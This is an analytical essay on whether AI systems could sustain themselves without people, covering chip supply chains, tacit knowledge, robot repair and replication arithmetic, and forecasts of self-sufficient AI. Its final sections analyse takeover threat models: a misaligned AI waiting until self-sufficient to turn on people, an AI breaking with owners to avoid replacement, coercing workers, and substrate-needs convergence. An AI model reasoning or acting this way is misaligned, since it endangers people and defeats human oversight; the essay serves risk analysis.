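ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines use extreme ultraviolet light, which a laser produces by hitting some 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Only the German firm Zeiss makes these mirrors. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts from thousands of suppliers. Some of those parts are chips, so chip factories need existing chips to make new ones.

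AI Impacts also emphasises that each step has only a few key companies, in different parts of the world. Sometimes a step has a single supplier because the market is too small for two firms to recover their development costs, not because nobody else could do the job. Chipmakers can also work around some of these bottlenecks. TSMC made Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip of 2020, without using extreme ultraviolet light, and ASML has a competitor in the older kind of lithography machine.

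A stockpile could not replace the supply chain for long. Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating for wafers, generally keeps for a year or less, and pumps, filters, seals and gases constantly need replacing. An AI that took over a complete chip factory would soon need the chemical plants as well.

### What the instructions leave out

Von Neumann's constructor works because its tape describes the machine completely. No such description exists for a chip factory. Much of what keeps it running is tacit knowledge that practitioners have not written down.

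In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of carbon dioxide laser. The design had been published in scientific journals, but Collins found that nobody had built a working laser from written sources alone. Everyone who succeeded had been in contact with someone who already had one, and even that didn't guarantee success. The articles omitted some details, such as the need to keep a certain electrical lead short. Some builders had kept it short because they copied the layout of a working laser, without knowing that the length mattered.

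Chip companies have the same problem on a far larger scale. Intel responded with a policy called "Copy Exactly!". Engineers setting up a new factory reproduced the equipment, settings and even pipework of an existing one, because they could not be sure which details mattered. Von Neumann's copier similarly reproduces its instructions without interpreting them. But Intel's policy requires a working original and people who can tell whether the copy matches.

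TSMC's factory in Arizona shows how long it can take to transfer tacit knowledge, even in good conditions. The company announced the project in 2020 and planned to start production in 2024. In 2023 it postponed production to 2025, citing a shortage of workers with the skills to install the equipment, and brought in experienced technicians from Taiwan. It had also sent newly hired American engineers to Taiwan for training. Local unions disputed that American workers were the problem, and costs and regulations differed too, so we can't attribute the whole delay to a lack of tacit knowledge.

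The factory eventually began production in late 2024, and TSMC said the share of its chips that worked was comparable to that in Taiwan. So the knowledge does transfer, given a few years, existing suppliers and people who already have it. An AI on its own would not have those people, though it might have their records. AI Impacts adds that good robot hands would not solve this, because most people have hands that could do a chip technician's work but would still have to learn the job.

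An AI might learn tacit knowledge faster than people do. It could run experiments around the clock and record every movement and measurement. Once one robot had acquired a skill, the AI could copy it to all the others, whereas each human apprentice has to learn it separately. A hidden detail like the length of Collins's electrical lead would then have to be discovered only once. Tacit knowledge would therefore delay the AI rather than stop it permanently, but the AI would have to learn what it needed before its existing chips wore out.

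### Would slower methods be enough?

People who think an AI could rebuild the chain more easily point out that today's methods are designed to make billions of chips at the lowest possible cost, so companies pay for fast but very complicated machines. A system that only had to replace its own chips could use simpler methods that no company would consider. The usual example is electron-beam lithography, in which a beam draws the circuit directly on the wafer. It needs no mask or extreme ultraviolet light, and laboratories already use it to draw very fine features.

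The drawback is speed. The beam has to deliver a certain electric charge to every spot it draws, so the time for one layer is

time = dose × area / beam current.

A typical dose might be 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre, and a fine beam might carry 10 nanoamperes. Nvidia's H100 chip has an area of about 8 square centimetres. If the pattern covers half of that, the beam takes about 11 hours to write one layer. ASML's machines can expose at least 160 wafers an hour, each with about 60 chips of this size, so they are around 100,000 times as fast.

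If the chip needs 60 layers, the beam would take four weeks to draw it, and one machine could make about 13 chips a year. That is far too slow for commercial production. But the wear-out fleet in the previous section, whose chips ran for 7.1 years on average, would need only about 14,000 new chips a year to keep 100,000 running. Making them would take nearly 1,100 machines if every chip worked. A fleet of 1,000 chips would need only 11 machines. If just one chip in ten worked, as might well happen at first, each fleet would need ten times as many machines.

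Drawing only the 15 finest layers with the beam, and using ordinary light for the rest, would cut the number of machines to a quarter. Mask makers already have machines with more than 250,000 beams and a total current about 100 times that assumed here. Eleven of those could supply the fleet of 100,000. But they are complicated machines from very few suppliers, so using them would bring back much of the problem the simpler method was meant to avoid.

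The reply is right about throughput for small fleets but doubtful for large ones. Its main weakness is that an electron beam replaces only one stage of the process. The system would still have to purify silicon, grow crystals, make photoresist, and etch and coat the wafers without letting in dust. In 2018 Sam Zeloof, an American student, made a working chip in his parents' garage, which shows that the basic steps don't require a giant factory. But he bought the silicon, and his chip had six transistors, while an H100 has 80 billion.

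Chips with coarser features are much easier to make, but need more area and more electricity for the same calculation. How coarse an AI's chips could be depends on how much computing it needs to run itself and its factories, which nobody knows.

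## Whether robots could do the repairs and rebuild from salvage

Until an AI could make chips, it would have to keep its existing computers running, along with their power and cooling. Software can find many of the faults, but something with arms has to fix them. Machines already do much of the routine work, and people do most of the mending, fetching and clearing:

| Job | What machines already do | What people mostly do |
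|---|---|---|
| Swapping servers and cables | Detect faults, restart servers, move some racks | Pull out parts, fit new ones, plug in cables |
| Clearing filters and screens | Measure blockages, rake some screens | Fit new filters, free jammed rakes |
| Replacing pumps | Switch to a standby pump | Drain the pipe, unbolt the old pump, fit another |
| Repairing power lines | Inspect lines from drones, isolate faults | Reach the site, clear trees, hang new cable |
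| Mining | Drive ore trucks, drill some holes | Repair trucks and crushers, clear blockages |
| Making chips | Carry wafers between machines and process them | Clean, adjust and repair the machines |

### Robots at work in 2026

A data centre is one of the easier places for a repair robot to work because it has flat floors, standard racks and an owner who can afford experiments. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) summarises what current and former Meta workers told the magazine WIRED about the company's trials. Two robots with two arms each have been swapping network cables at a site in Iowa since June 2025. Elsewhere, a single arm turns servers off and on, and other machines push components back into their sockets.

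After more than a year, Meta's cabling robots are still slower than technicians and work under supervision. The company has acknowledged internally that robots can't yet handle the dense cabling of Nvidia's GB300 systems. Its older inventory robots have trouble with corners and cables, and their greyscale cameras can't tell a red light from a green one. One worker guessed that a successful cabling system, which Meta doesn't have yet, could remove up to 80 per cent of the work in some roles. Helen Oleynikova, who runs Exclaim Robotics, told WIRED there had been "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution".

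There is less evidence from power stations. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) shows a humanoid inspecting power equipment in August, but it was at a Beijing trade show and made no repairs. A Japanese railway company has used a large two-armed robot on a crane to maintain overhead lines since 2024, but a person controls it from the cab of a truck. Driverless trucks have carried ore in Australian mines for more than 15 years, but mechanics keep them running. Lee suspects that chip plants have also automated most of their routine work and still need people because the machines sometimes break.

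Automation has generally reached repetitive work first and repairs last, because repairs vary so much. An AI without people would need automated repairs first, since a mine with driverless trucks but no mechanics would run only until the trucks broke down.

### How many humanoids there are, and how long they work

Humanoid robots are of special interest because people built ladders, valves and crawl spaces for human bodies. Production is growing fast. Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reports a count by the market research firm Counterpoint of more than 38,000 humanoids shipped in the first nine months of 2026, over 16,000 of them in the third quarter. About 16,000 were made in the whole of 2025, by the estimate of Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*

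These counts are rough. The highest for the first half of 2026 is over twice the lowest, possibly because they don't all count the same machines as humanoid. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists 19,100 from one research firm, more than 22,000 from Counterpoint, and over 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese makers. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) gives nearly 25,000 from another firm, and Tao and Zhang's article gives more than 40,000 from a second Chinese industry body. AgiBot, the largest maker, had built 20,000 in total by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

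Few of these robots do work like a technician's. 杨 (2026) reports Counterpoint's figures for the first half of the year in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*. More than 60 per cent of the robots went to entertainment, education and the collection of training data. Guiding visitors and shoppers took about 19 per cent, manufacturing 13 and logistics 5, so only about 4,000 of the 22,000 went to factories and warehouses.

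Manufacturers publish figures on sales more readily than on breakdowns. Unitree, the second-largest maker, says its G1 model runs for about two hours on a charge. Short battery life needn't stop the work, since a rival, UBTech, has a humanoid that changes its own battery in about three minutes. The American company Figure reported in 2025 that its robots had run for more than 1,250 hours at a BMW car plant over 11 months and loaded over 90,000 metal parts. The forearm failed most often. The total doesn't show how long a robot worked between repairs. For comparison, a person who works 40 hours a week for 30 years works about 60,000 hours.

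Robot hands are improving, but they are also gaining parts that can fail. Tesla's current Optimus robot has about 50 actuators, the devices that move its joints, in each hand. The skin of a human palm and fingers has roughly 17,000 touch receptors and can heal when damaged.

### Better software or better bodies?

If Cotra is right that software limits today's humanoid robots more than their bodies do, better AI could turn existing robots into useful workers, and there would soon be many of them. Lee, who doubts their bodies as well as their software, says that dancing looks difficult but suits robots, whereas picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right amount of force.

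Their interviewer, Clara Collier, mentioned an argument by the roboticist Rodney Brooks that robots lack the sensors to record what a human hand feels, so software has no such data to learn dexterity from. Collier also gave the usual reply, that robots can use other senses instead. A self-driving car's cameras are worse than human eyes in some ways, but the car can also use radar and laser scanners.

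We can partly separate the two explanations by letting a person control the robot. If the person can do the job through the robot's body, the body is good enough and the problem is the software. In 2024 researchers at Stanford University described Mobile ALOHA, a wheeled robot that cost about $32,000 and had two arms and simple grippers. It cooked meals and did housework with a person guiding it. Denain and Rivière similarly point out that the company Physical Intelligence has achieved precise work with simple grippers. This supports Cotra's view for light indoor tasks. It doesn't show that such a robot could lift a pump or climb a pole, or that it would still work a year later.

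Lee's stronger objection is about durability. As an illustration, he imagines a robot that works for a week before a motor in its elbow fails and it has to go back to the factory. He says an AI that needed only a thousand robots could constantly repair or replace them. But it would need far more than that, because the work is scattered around the world and has to be done on site, at a mine in Chile for example.

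He thinks cheap, reliable robots could do most tasks even with poor hands, though we might have to redesign machines with bigger knobs. His argument therefore depends more on robots breaking down than on their poor hands.

They also draw different lessons from vehicles. Cotra thinks control software was the main obstacle for self-driving cars. Lee replies that a decade ago Waymo's software already handled 99 per cent of cases, and nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99 per cent. Even now that the software works, building up a fleet takes years. He also describes the delivery company Starship, whose robots were already carrying lunches around a university campus when he visited six years earlier. The robots still aren't everywhere, and he suspects that repairs and human help made them too expensive to be very profitable.

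The Starship example is good evidence about how quickly firms adopt robots, but weaker evidence about what robots could do for an AI with no other workers. A robot can be too expensive for delivering lunch and still be worth repairing when no other worker is available.

### How fast production could grow

Denain and Rivière, writing for the research group Epoch AI, asked how quickly factories could respond if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. Production of humanoid robots doubled about every six months from 2022 to 2025, but they distrusted this trend because it started from a tiny base and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing.

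They then looked at past surges in demand. American fighter plane production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. In the most comparable cases, a surge multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. They assumed that production of humanoid robots would reach 200,000 a year by the end of 2027 and that demand would then jump. Three years of growth at wartime rates would bring production to between 10 and 30 million a year.

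Finally, they checked what could limit production of humanoid robots. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if money is unlimited, and usually two years or more in the West. Most parts, such as cameras, bearings and batteries, are plentiful. The scarcest are precision reducers, gearboxes that turn a motor's speed into force. Each humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, including six of the type used in heavily loaded joints. The world makes about 3 million of that type a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids, or about 30 times the number made in 2025. Manufacturers could expand quickly, because making reducers doesn't require clean rooms or the extreme precision of chipmaking.

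These limits brought the estimate down. Denain and Rivière consider production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. They think more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. Complex hands like those of Optimus could triple the number of reducers per robot, which would cut the 5 to 10 million to roughly 2 to 3 million if reducers were the only limit.

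The study assumes, rather than forecasts, that robots will become this capable by 2027. It also assumes that people run the factories, and it mostly leaves aside robots that build robots. Its estimates therefore suggest how many robots an AI without people might start with. Whether that number then grew or shrank would depend on what the robots could do.

### How many successors a robot must build

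The condition for growth is the same as for any lineage. On average, each robot must build more than one successor before it fails for good. Suppose a robot works for L hours in its life and can spend a share s of them on building robots, and that one new robot takes w hours of robot labour, including the labour in its parts. The average number of successors is then

R = sL/w.

Suppose a robot works 4,000 hours a year and lasts five years on average, so L is 20,000 hours. If it spends three quarters of that time on power, computers and repairs, it has 5,000 hours left for building. If a new robot takes 4,000 hours to build, R is 1.25. With constant rates of building and failure, the population would grow by about 5 per cent a year and double in 14 years. If robots lasted only 15,000 hours, R would be 0.94 and the population would slowly die out.

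Small groups are again more likely to die out through bad luck. If robots fail and finish building new robots at random times, the chance that a group of n robots eventually dies out is (1/R)ⁿ. With R at 1.25, that is 64 per cent for two robots and about 1 per cent for 20.

The value of w depends a lot on the parts or materials the robots start with. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories making 10 million humanoids a year would need 40,000 to 120,000 workers. At 2,000 hours per worker a year, that is 8 to 24 hours of work per robot. But those workers receive finished motors, gears and chips, and robots that had to make everything from ore would need far more time. If robots could salvage good parts and build a successor in 500 hours, R in our example would be ten. R would then fall as good parts became harder to find.

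L depends on repair. If a robot breaks down at regular intervals and other robots can fix a certain share of the breakdowns, its average life is the interval divided by the share they can't fix:

| Time between breakdowns | 90% fixed | 99% fixed | 99.9% fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 10 weeks | 1.9 years | 19 years |
| One month | 10 months | 8.3 years | 83 years |
| Six months | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |

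The longest lives are unrealistic because some parts would eventually wear out with no replacement left. But the table suggests that even Lee's robot with the bad elbow could be good enough if other robots could fix almost all its breakdowns. With weekly breakdowns and the other figures unchanged, R is 0.48 if 99 per cent of breakdowns are fixed and 4.8 if 99.9 per cent are. The repairs also have to be quick. Robots that broke down weekly would spend a seventh of their working time on repairs if each repair took another robot a day, and all of it if each took a week.

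### Robots that take parts from other robots

The closest laboratory work to this was done at Columbia University, where Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Metabolism*, built a module called a Truss Link. It is a bar that can stretch from 28 to 43 centimetres and has a magnet at each end. One link can only crawl forwards and backwards, but several can join into a larger robot, which can then pick up more links or drop faulty ones.

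In the main experiment, six separate links formed a triangle and a three-pointed star, which joined to make a flat diamond with a tail. The diamond crawled off a ledge, leaned on an obstacle and folded itself into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with a triangular base. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick, which made it about two thirds faster at moving down a slope. In another test, a tetrahedron latched onto a fresh link and let go of one that was running out of power. It then toppled over twice to get into position and picked up the replacement.

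Wyder and colleagues don't allow outside machinery to help with the assembly, and the robots may receive only energy and robot parts. But people made the links, which cost more than $200 each in materials, and charged the batteries. They also built the course, with its slopes, ledge and obstacle, and steered the links from a keyboard.

Even so, folding into a tetrahedron was difficult. The team adjusted the course over 37 attempts, and after the last adjustment the robots first succeeded on the sixth try. The team needed 61 trials to work out how one robot could lift another into shape, and the final arrangement succeeded in three of ten attempts. Several robots that broke apart in a fall never reassembled.

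To see what the links would do without an operator, the team ran 2,000 simulations in which they moved at random for 20 minutes. The diamond with a tail formed in 44 per cent of the simulations, partly because the links started close together, but the tetrahedron never formed. Wyder and colleagues conclude that with more time the links could grow by chance alone. The simulations are compatible with that, but the chance of a tetrahedron forming in a 20-minute run could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 700.

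The experiments show that a robot designed for the purpose can replace a whole module without a person touching it. That is part of self-maintenance, and designing other robots around a few interchangeable modules would make them easier to repair. But no link made another link, so R was zero under the replacement condition.

### Rebuilding from scrap

Some people who write about AI risk think that an AI could get by with far less than a factory. They imagine an AI as capable as John von Neumann, running on a chip powered by a solar panel and controlling two robots. The robots could salvage more chips and panels to run more copies of the AI, and build more robots from old car parts. Solar panels last for decades, and careful cooling would help the chips last too. Abandoned homes and data centres would supply more of both. Restarting chip production would take a long time, but the AI would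 have decades to do it.

Solar panels would let the AI run without the grid, and a competent electrician could rewire those that shut off when the grid does. But a 400-watt panel averages perhaps 70 watts over a year, so a chip that draws 1,000 watts needs about 15 panels, plus batteries for the night. A server with eight such chips, which a large model needs, would take about 200 panels. Two robots could collect that many from nearby roofs, but it would take weeks of heavy work before the AI could run without its original power supply.

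Scrap seems plentiful. Industry has about 4.7 million robot arms in service, most with around six joints. If each joint has one precision reducer, that makes about 28 million reducers, enough for 1.4 million humanoids at 20 each. Many would be too heavy or too worn, but even a tenth of them would be enough for 140,000 humanoids, more than anyone has built so far. Batteries look harder to salvage, because lithium cells age even when nobody uses them. Without batteries, robots could draw power through a cable while working near their solar panels, but they couldn't travel to a mine that way.

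A more serious objection is that quality would fall with each generation. A robot made from car parts would be clumsier and less reliable than the one that built it, and building it would wear out the builder. If 100 robots started with an R of 1.25 and each generation lasted 10 per cent less time than the one before, they would build 125 successors, which would build 141, which would build 142. The next generation would number 130 and the one after that 106, and the line would eventually die out.

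Machines don't have to lose accuracy when they make other machines, however. In the nineteenth century, engineers learned to make flat metal plates three at a time. They compared the plates in pairs and scraped away the high spots until every pair matched, which can happen only if all three are flat. The finished plates were flatter than any the engineers had started with, and were used to make more accurate machine tools. An AI would also keep perfect copies of its designs, so a clumsy robot wouldn't pass on a worse plan. The objection is strongest for the first few generations, when the robots would be improvising with whatever they found and might fail before they had built a decent workshop.

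Another sceptic assumes much more equipment. Even if uploaded into a computer and given control of any 10,000 robots in the world, this person thinks it would be hard to survive for more than a few years and eventually make new GPUs. The sceptic thinks a realistic start would need at least a data centre, a power plant, a robot factory and a few dozen robots with human-level skills. Defenders of salvage ask why all 10,000 robots would break beyond repair within a few years when they could use spare parts from the whole planet.

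Both sides could be right about the robots they have in mind. If the 10,000 robots lasted a year on average and couldn't repair or replace one another, about 67 would be left after five years and probably none after ten. If each broke down every week but the robots could repair 99.9 per cent of the breakdowns, about 5,900 would still be working after ten years, even if they built no new ones. The sceptic expected general-purpose robots within a few years, so the doubt is mainly about present machines.

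### What would settle it

The salvage argument assumes an AI that can learn any trade from manuals and experiments. This assumption affects every number in the replacement condition, because a better mechanic fixes more faults, works faster and can use more of the scrap. It is more plausible than it was a few years ago, although an AI that is good at mathematics or programming may not be good at freeing a seized bearing. Even an AI that knew how to free the bearing might not have a robot strong or precise enough to do it.

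Robot skill is therefore the assumption that most needs evidence, and it would be fairly cheap to test. Someone could put 20 robots in a workshop with tools, spare parts and a capable AI, keep people out for a year, and count how many robots still worked at the end. In a harder version, the robots would get scrapped cars instead of spare parts, and the result would be the number of new robots they built. Meta's cabling trials don't test this, because technicians supervise the robots.

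How long the robots have to learn depends mainly on the surviving stocks of parts. If chips last for decades and the AI needs only a few thousand at a time, its robots can fail at many repairs before they succeed. But if a shared defect ruins most of the chips in year six, or the batteries wear out before anyone can make new ones, even skilled robots could run out of time.

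## Forecasts of AI that can survive without people

Nobody has tested whether AI can survive without people, and forecasts of when it could differ by decades. On 5 January 2026, Cotra wrote that self-sufficient AI, which must be able to keep copying itself indefinitely, might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten. By that forecast, AI systems left alone from early 2036 could probably keep running and growing for centuries.

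Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens. That leaves a 30 to 40 per cent chance that it happens more than 50 years from now.

We can compare the two forecasts as hazard rates, treating the arrival of self-sufficient AI like the failure of a part. Cotra's forecast of a more than even chance within ten years implies an average hazard of at least 6.9 per cent a year, while Lee's of less than 10 per cent within 20 years implies at most 0.53 per cent. So in a typical year of the near future, Cotra considers the event at least 13 times as likely as Lee does.

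Cotra chose such an extreme milestone because vaguer ones hide disagreements. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, she described a panel on which seven or eight of ten people expected that by 2030 AI would be able to do everything humans can. Eight of the ten also expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When Cotra pressed them, several said that "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) was a loose term and that we more or less had it already.

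### Why the dates differ

In the same 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra expects AI to beat the best human experts at any job they can do from a computer, probably in the early 2030s. This AI could use human labour to build robots for itself. Within perhaps a year or two, the robots might do everything needed to make more AI, from gathering raw materials to repairing chip factories. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra also doubts that regulation, workplace culture or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry's adoption of sufficiently capable AI by more than a couple of years.

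Lee thinks scaling up robot production would take much longer. He estimates 10 to 20 years to go from a prototype with all the abilities of a human body to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots, and he doesn't think anyone is close to such a prototype. Making 100 million robots in ten years is compatible with Denain and Rivière's estimates, since it would take 10 million a year, the top of the range they consider plausible for the end of 2030. But that range assumes that capable robots arrive in 2027, which Lee doubts.

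Their interviewer, Clara Collier, also noted that chipmakers have a strong reason to automate their factories, but thousands of suppliers further up the chain have less to gain. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to solve this. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess separately, but AI learned to code, write essays and hold conversations at around the same time, from training on a very broad range of text. If robots learn physical skills the same way, nobody will need a separate project to automate each obscure supplier. This is plausible, but text was already available in vast quantities, and nobody has a comparable record of how people use their hands.

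Lee and Cotra both argue from past forecasting errors. Lee's examples, delivery robots and self-driving cars, took longer than people expected, while software has recently improved faster than Cotra forecast. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reviews her January forecast of the longest programming tasks the best AI could complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a human expert. The best model then managed tasks of about five hours, and she expected 24 hours by the end of the year. The next version, released two and a half months after the five-hour model, managed about 12. That would be a doubling every two months, though the margin of error on the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Forecasting errors about robots and cars are weak evidence about software, and vice versa, but a self-sufficient AI would need both software and machines.

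### Six milestones

Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, divides the path to self-sufficiency into stages according to how much output a sector would lose without people. Today every major sector would lose all its output. Machines are not yet adequate at farming, for example, because they would produce nothing without farmers, even though farmers might lose well over 90 per cent of their yields without machines.

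| Milestone | Effect of removing people | Cotra's timing for AI research, as of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Output falls steeply, but not to zero | Within a couple of years, so by about 2028 |
| Parity | Output falls less than it would without the AIs | Perhaps another couple of years, so about 2030 |
| Supremacy | Output rises | Within another year, so about 2031 |

The same three stages apply to AI production, which covers chips, chip factories, their equipment, power plants and everything else AI runs on. That makes six milestones. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects the production milestones to follow once research supremacy has produced AI that can learn new skills from far less data. The remaining work would mainly be building enough robots and deploying AI in enough places.

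Cotra places barely self-sufficient AI well before production supremacy, so the January forecast implies that production adequacy is more likely than not by early 2036. But adequacy isn't enough by itself. Suppose an industry without people could make 1,000 chips a year, and each lasted 7.1 years on average, as in the wear-out fleet described earlier. It could keep only about 7,100 running. An AI population that started with 100,000 chips would shrink to that size, and it would meet Cotra's definition only if it could then grow.

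The dates forecast for research already look too late. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) discusses an investigation by METR at Anthropic, a leading AI company. METR found that Anthropic's AI capabilities advanced about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous 12 months, and that AI automation was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued. Cotra estimates that AI must be making each researcher work about ten times as fast to have this effect.

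A tenfold speed-up doesn't show that AI research has reached parity, or even adequacy, because it measures only the loss from removing the AIs. Cotra's estimate uses a simple model in which the pace of new ideas rises with the square root of research labour, because researchers also need computers for their experiments. In that model, removing the AIs would cut labour to a tenth and the pace of new ideas to about 32 per cent of their previous levels. Parity requires the AIs to keep up at least that pace without the researchers. Even with a tenfold speed-up, the AIs could get completely stuck alone, and Cotra thought in April that they probably would.

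In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, build on METR's findings. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. This milestone is almost the same as research parity, and their forecast is about three years earlier than Cotra's April estimate.

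Reaching the research milestones earlier would bring the production milestones forward only if research is what limits production. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, disagreed less in conversation than Patel had expected. Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance that rapid self-improvement will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50 per cent. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, which is later than Cotra's date for self-sufficiency and much earlier than Lee's.

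*Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (Cotra, 2026) describes the remaining dispute as one about how fast physical technology would improve. Suppose that in 2028 AI could do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. The question is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year. If a workable robot body is 30 years away at the old pace, it would take 15 years at double speed and three at ten times the speed. Two people who agree about AI research could therefore disagree by more than a decade about when that robot body would arrive.

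### How many people AI still needs

Cotra and Lee both think AI will depend on fewer and fewer people before it depends on none. Cotra proposed counting the people AI still needs, starting with a map of the whole production chain. She guessed the number was in the tens of millions, and Lee agreed. Nobody seems to have published a count since.

Anyone estimating how many people AI depends on would have to decide whom to count. Suppose 20 million people keep the world's power systems running and data centres use 2 per cent of the electricity. A proportional share would be 400,000 people, but the data centres would soon lose power if the other 19.6 million stopped work, because power lines need repair crews no matter who uses the electricity. The estimate also depends on the period it covers. An AI would need grid operators within hours, but chip engineers only as its chips wore out. The workers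 also need food and medical care, which adds farmers and doctors to the count.

The number of people AI needs would not necessarily fall smoothly to zero. If AI needs 30 million people today, automating 99 per cent of their work would leave 300,000, and reducing that to 3,000 would require automating 99.99 per cent. Cotra thinks a large AI population might one day need millions of robots but only thousands of people. Lee disagrees, because the work that robots can't do is spread across the world. If the supply chain had 20,000 mines, plants and depots, and each needed one person present around the clock, that alone would require 84,000 people working 40 hours a week.

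These people might not need much expertise. Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which AI makes all the important decisions and people with cameras and earpieces do what it tells them. Lee thinks this would be possible in theory a decade or more before robots could do everything, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. We would therefore want to count all the people AI needs and, separately, those whose skills it couldn't replace by giving someone else instructions through an earpiece. The second number would probably fall much sooner.

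### Would an AI undermine itself?

Self-sufficiency matters in threat models, which are accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe, because an AI that still needed people would lose its support if they were gone. AI Impacts makes this argument against scenarios in which people suddenly lose a conflict with AI. Both sides can lose a conflict, and an AI with long-term goals has to survive to pursue them. It would be risking those goals by relying on skills it had never tried out.

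The post answers four objections:

- *The AI could work out how to run everything alone.* Perhaps, but it couldn't be confident of this without testing it.
- *It could test the skills first.* People would find it much easier to notice an AI making chips or running its own grid than to notice that it was lying about its aims.
- *It could persuade or force skilled workers to help.* It would need all the relevant workers, who live in many countries, and this is much harder than winning over a small group it had chosen.
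- *It might not care whether it survived.* Then the argument fails, but so does much of the reason for expecting an AI to seek power, since that reason also assumes long-term goals.

The reply about testing is the weakest, because the tests may not need to be secret. Cotra expects companies to automate mines, power plants and chip factories for profit. An AI could then learn everything it needed with the approval of its owners, who would welcome its success. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises a scenario in which a misaligned AI (one whose aims conflict with people's) could turn against people as early as 2030, after it has automated enough of the economy to survive without them. Because the AI waits until then, AI Impacts' argument doesn't count against this scenario.

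A commenter on the AI Impacts post objects that it omits the AI's perspective and so leaves out obvious ways to reduce the difficulties. For example, the post puts the life of GPUs at about five to seven years, but an AI could keep some chips switched off and run the rest cooler. If no shared defect ruined them, the AI might have decades rather than a few years to learn chipmaking.

An AI might also accept poor odds if its alternatives were worse. An AI that gave itself a 30 per cent chance of managing alone would be foolish to break with people if working with them gave it a 90 per cent chance of achieving its goals. But if it expected its owners to replace it next year with a model that had different goals, doing nothing might leave it only a 5 per cent chance, and breaking with them would improve its odds. So AI Impacts' argument is most reassuring about an AI that would lose little by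 waiting, but such an AI could also wait until it was self-sufficient.

### Control without independence

An AI could control people while still depending on them, just as kings have ruled for thousands of years without growing their own food. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra considers it plausible that AI systems could take over and keep firm control while people still did essential physical work. She therefore warns against waiting for self-sufficient AI before adopting safety measures. She also suggests watching for smaller steps toward self-sufficiency, since an AI that tried to take over soon would probably try to become more self-sufficient.

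If AI needs tens of millions of willing workers, they can make its position very difficult by refusing to work. Cotra points out that once it needs only thousands or hundreds, a small group who were coerced or chose to help could be enough. That point could come years before full independence, and we can infer little about its timing from Lee's median of 50 years for self-sufficiency.

Yamakawa thinks AI's dependence on people could help the two coexist. As long as AI can't maintain its own hardware, people have physical abilities to bargain with, and both sides gain from the exchange. People might delay self-sustaining technology to keep this advantage. But Yamakawa warns that an AI that wanted to continue existing might treat the delay as hostile. An AI might also use its dependence as a reason to force people to work.

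To bargain, people must also be able to make a credible threat to stop work. A single electrician who walks out can be replaced, so workers would have to act together across competing companies and countries. Delaying automation would also require coordination, since any firm that automated its upkeep while others held back would save money. People are also coming to depend on AI, so stopping work would hurt them too. Yamakawa's argument therefore seems right about why AI's dependence on people is worth keeping, but it gives less reason to expect that people will manage to keep it.

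Yamakawa also forecasts that full independence could take more than a century. This figure comes from asking versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to rate the difficulty of 21 technologies, on a scale from 1 to 5, with different amounts of human help. Level 5 meant a problem might take over a century. In two of the five runs, many technologies were rated at a century or more on Earth without human help. In two others, nearly all were rated at several decades to a century, with self-replication among the exceptions. In the fifth run, the problems were instead rated easier the less people helped.

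Yamakawa warns against trusting these predictions too much, and they deserve little weight. The models' answers reflected common opinion from a few years ago, and the scale converted vague difficulty ratings into years. One of the technologies rated hardest was understanding human ethics, which an AI wouldn't need to run a power station. The ratings do suggest, reasonably, that human help would make AI self-sufficient sooner. If so, people are doing the most to end AI's dependence on them while they have the most bargaining power.

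### Machinery that evolves towards its own needs

The arguments so far concern what an AI would choose to do. Forrest Landry, a philosopher, and Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the research programme AI Safety Camp, argue that the AI's choices might not matter in the long run. They call their argument "substrate-needs convergence", and it begins where Yamakawa's bargaining period ends, with machinery that already maintains and reproduces itself:

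1. Self-sufficient machinery consists of a great many parts and programs, which it keeps replacing, copying and changing.
2. Some variants happen to affect their surroundings in ways that lead to more copies of themselves.
3. Those variants become more common, whether or not anyone intended it.
4. Machines do best in conditions very different from those that people need.
5. Over time, the machinery would therefore change the world to suit itself, and no control system could detect and correct all the changes that harmed people.

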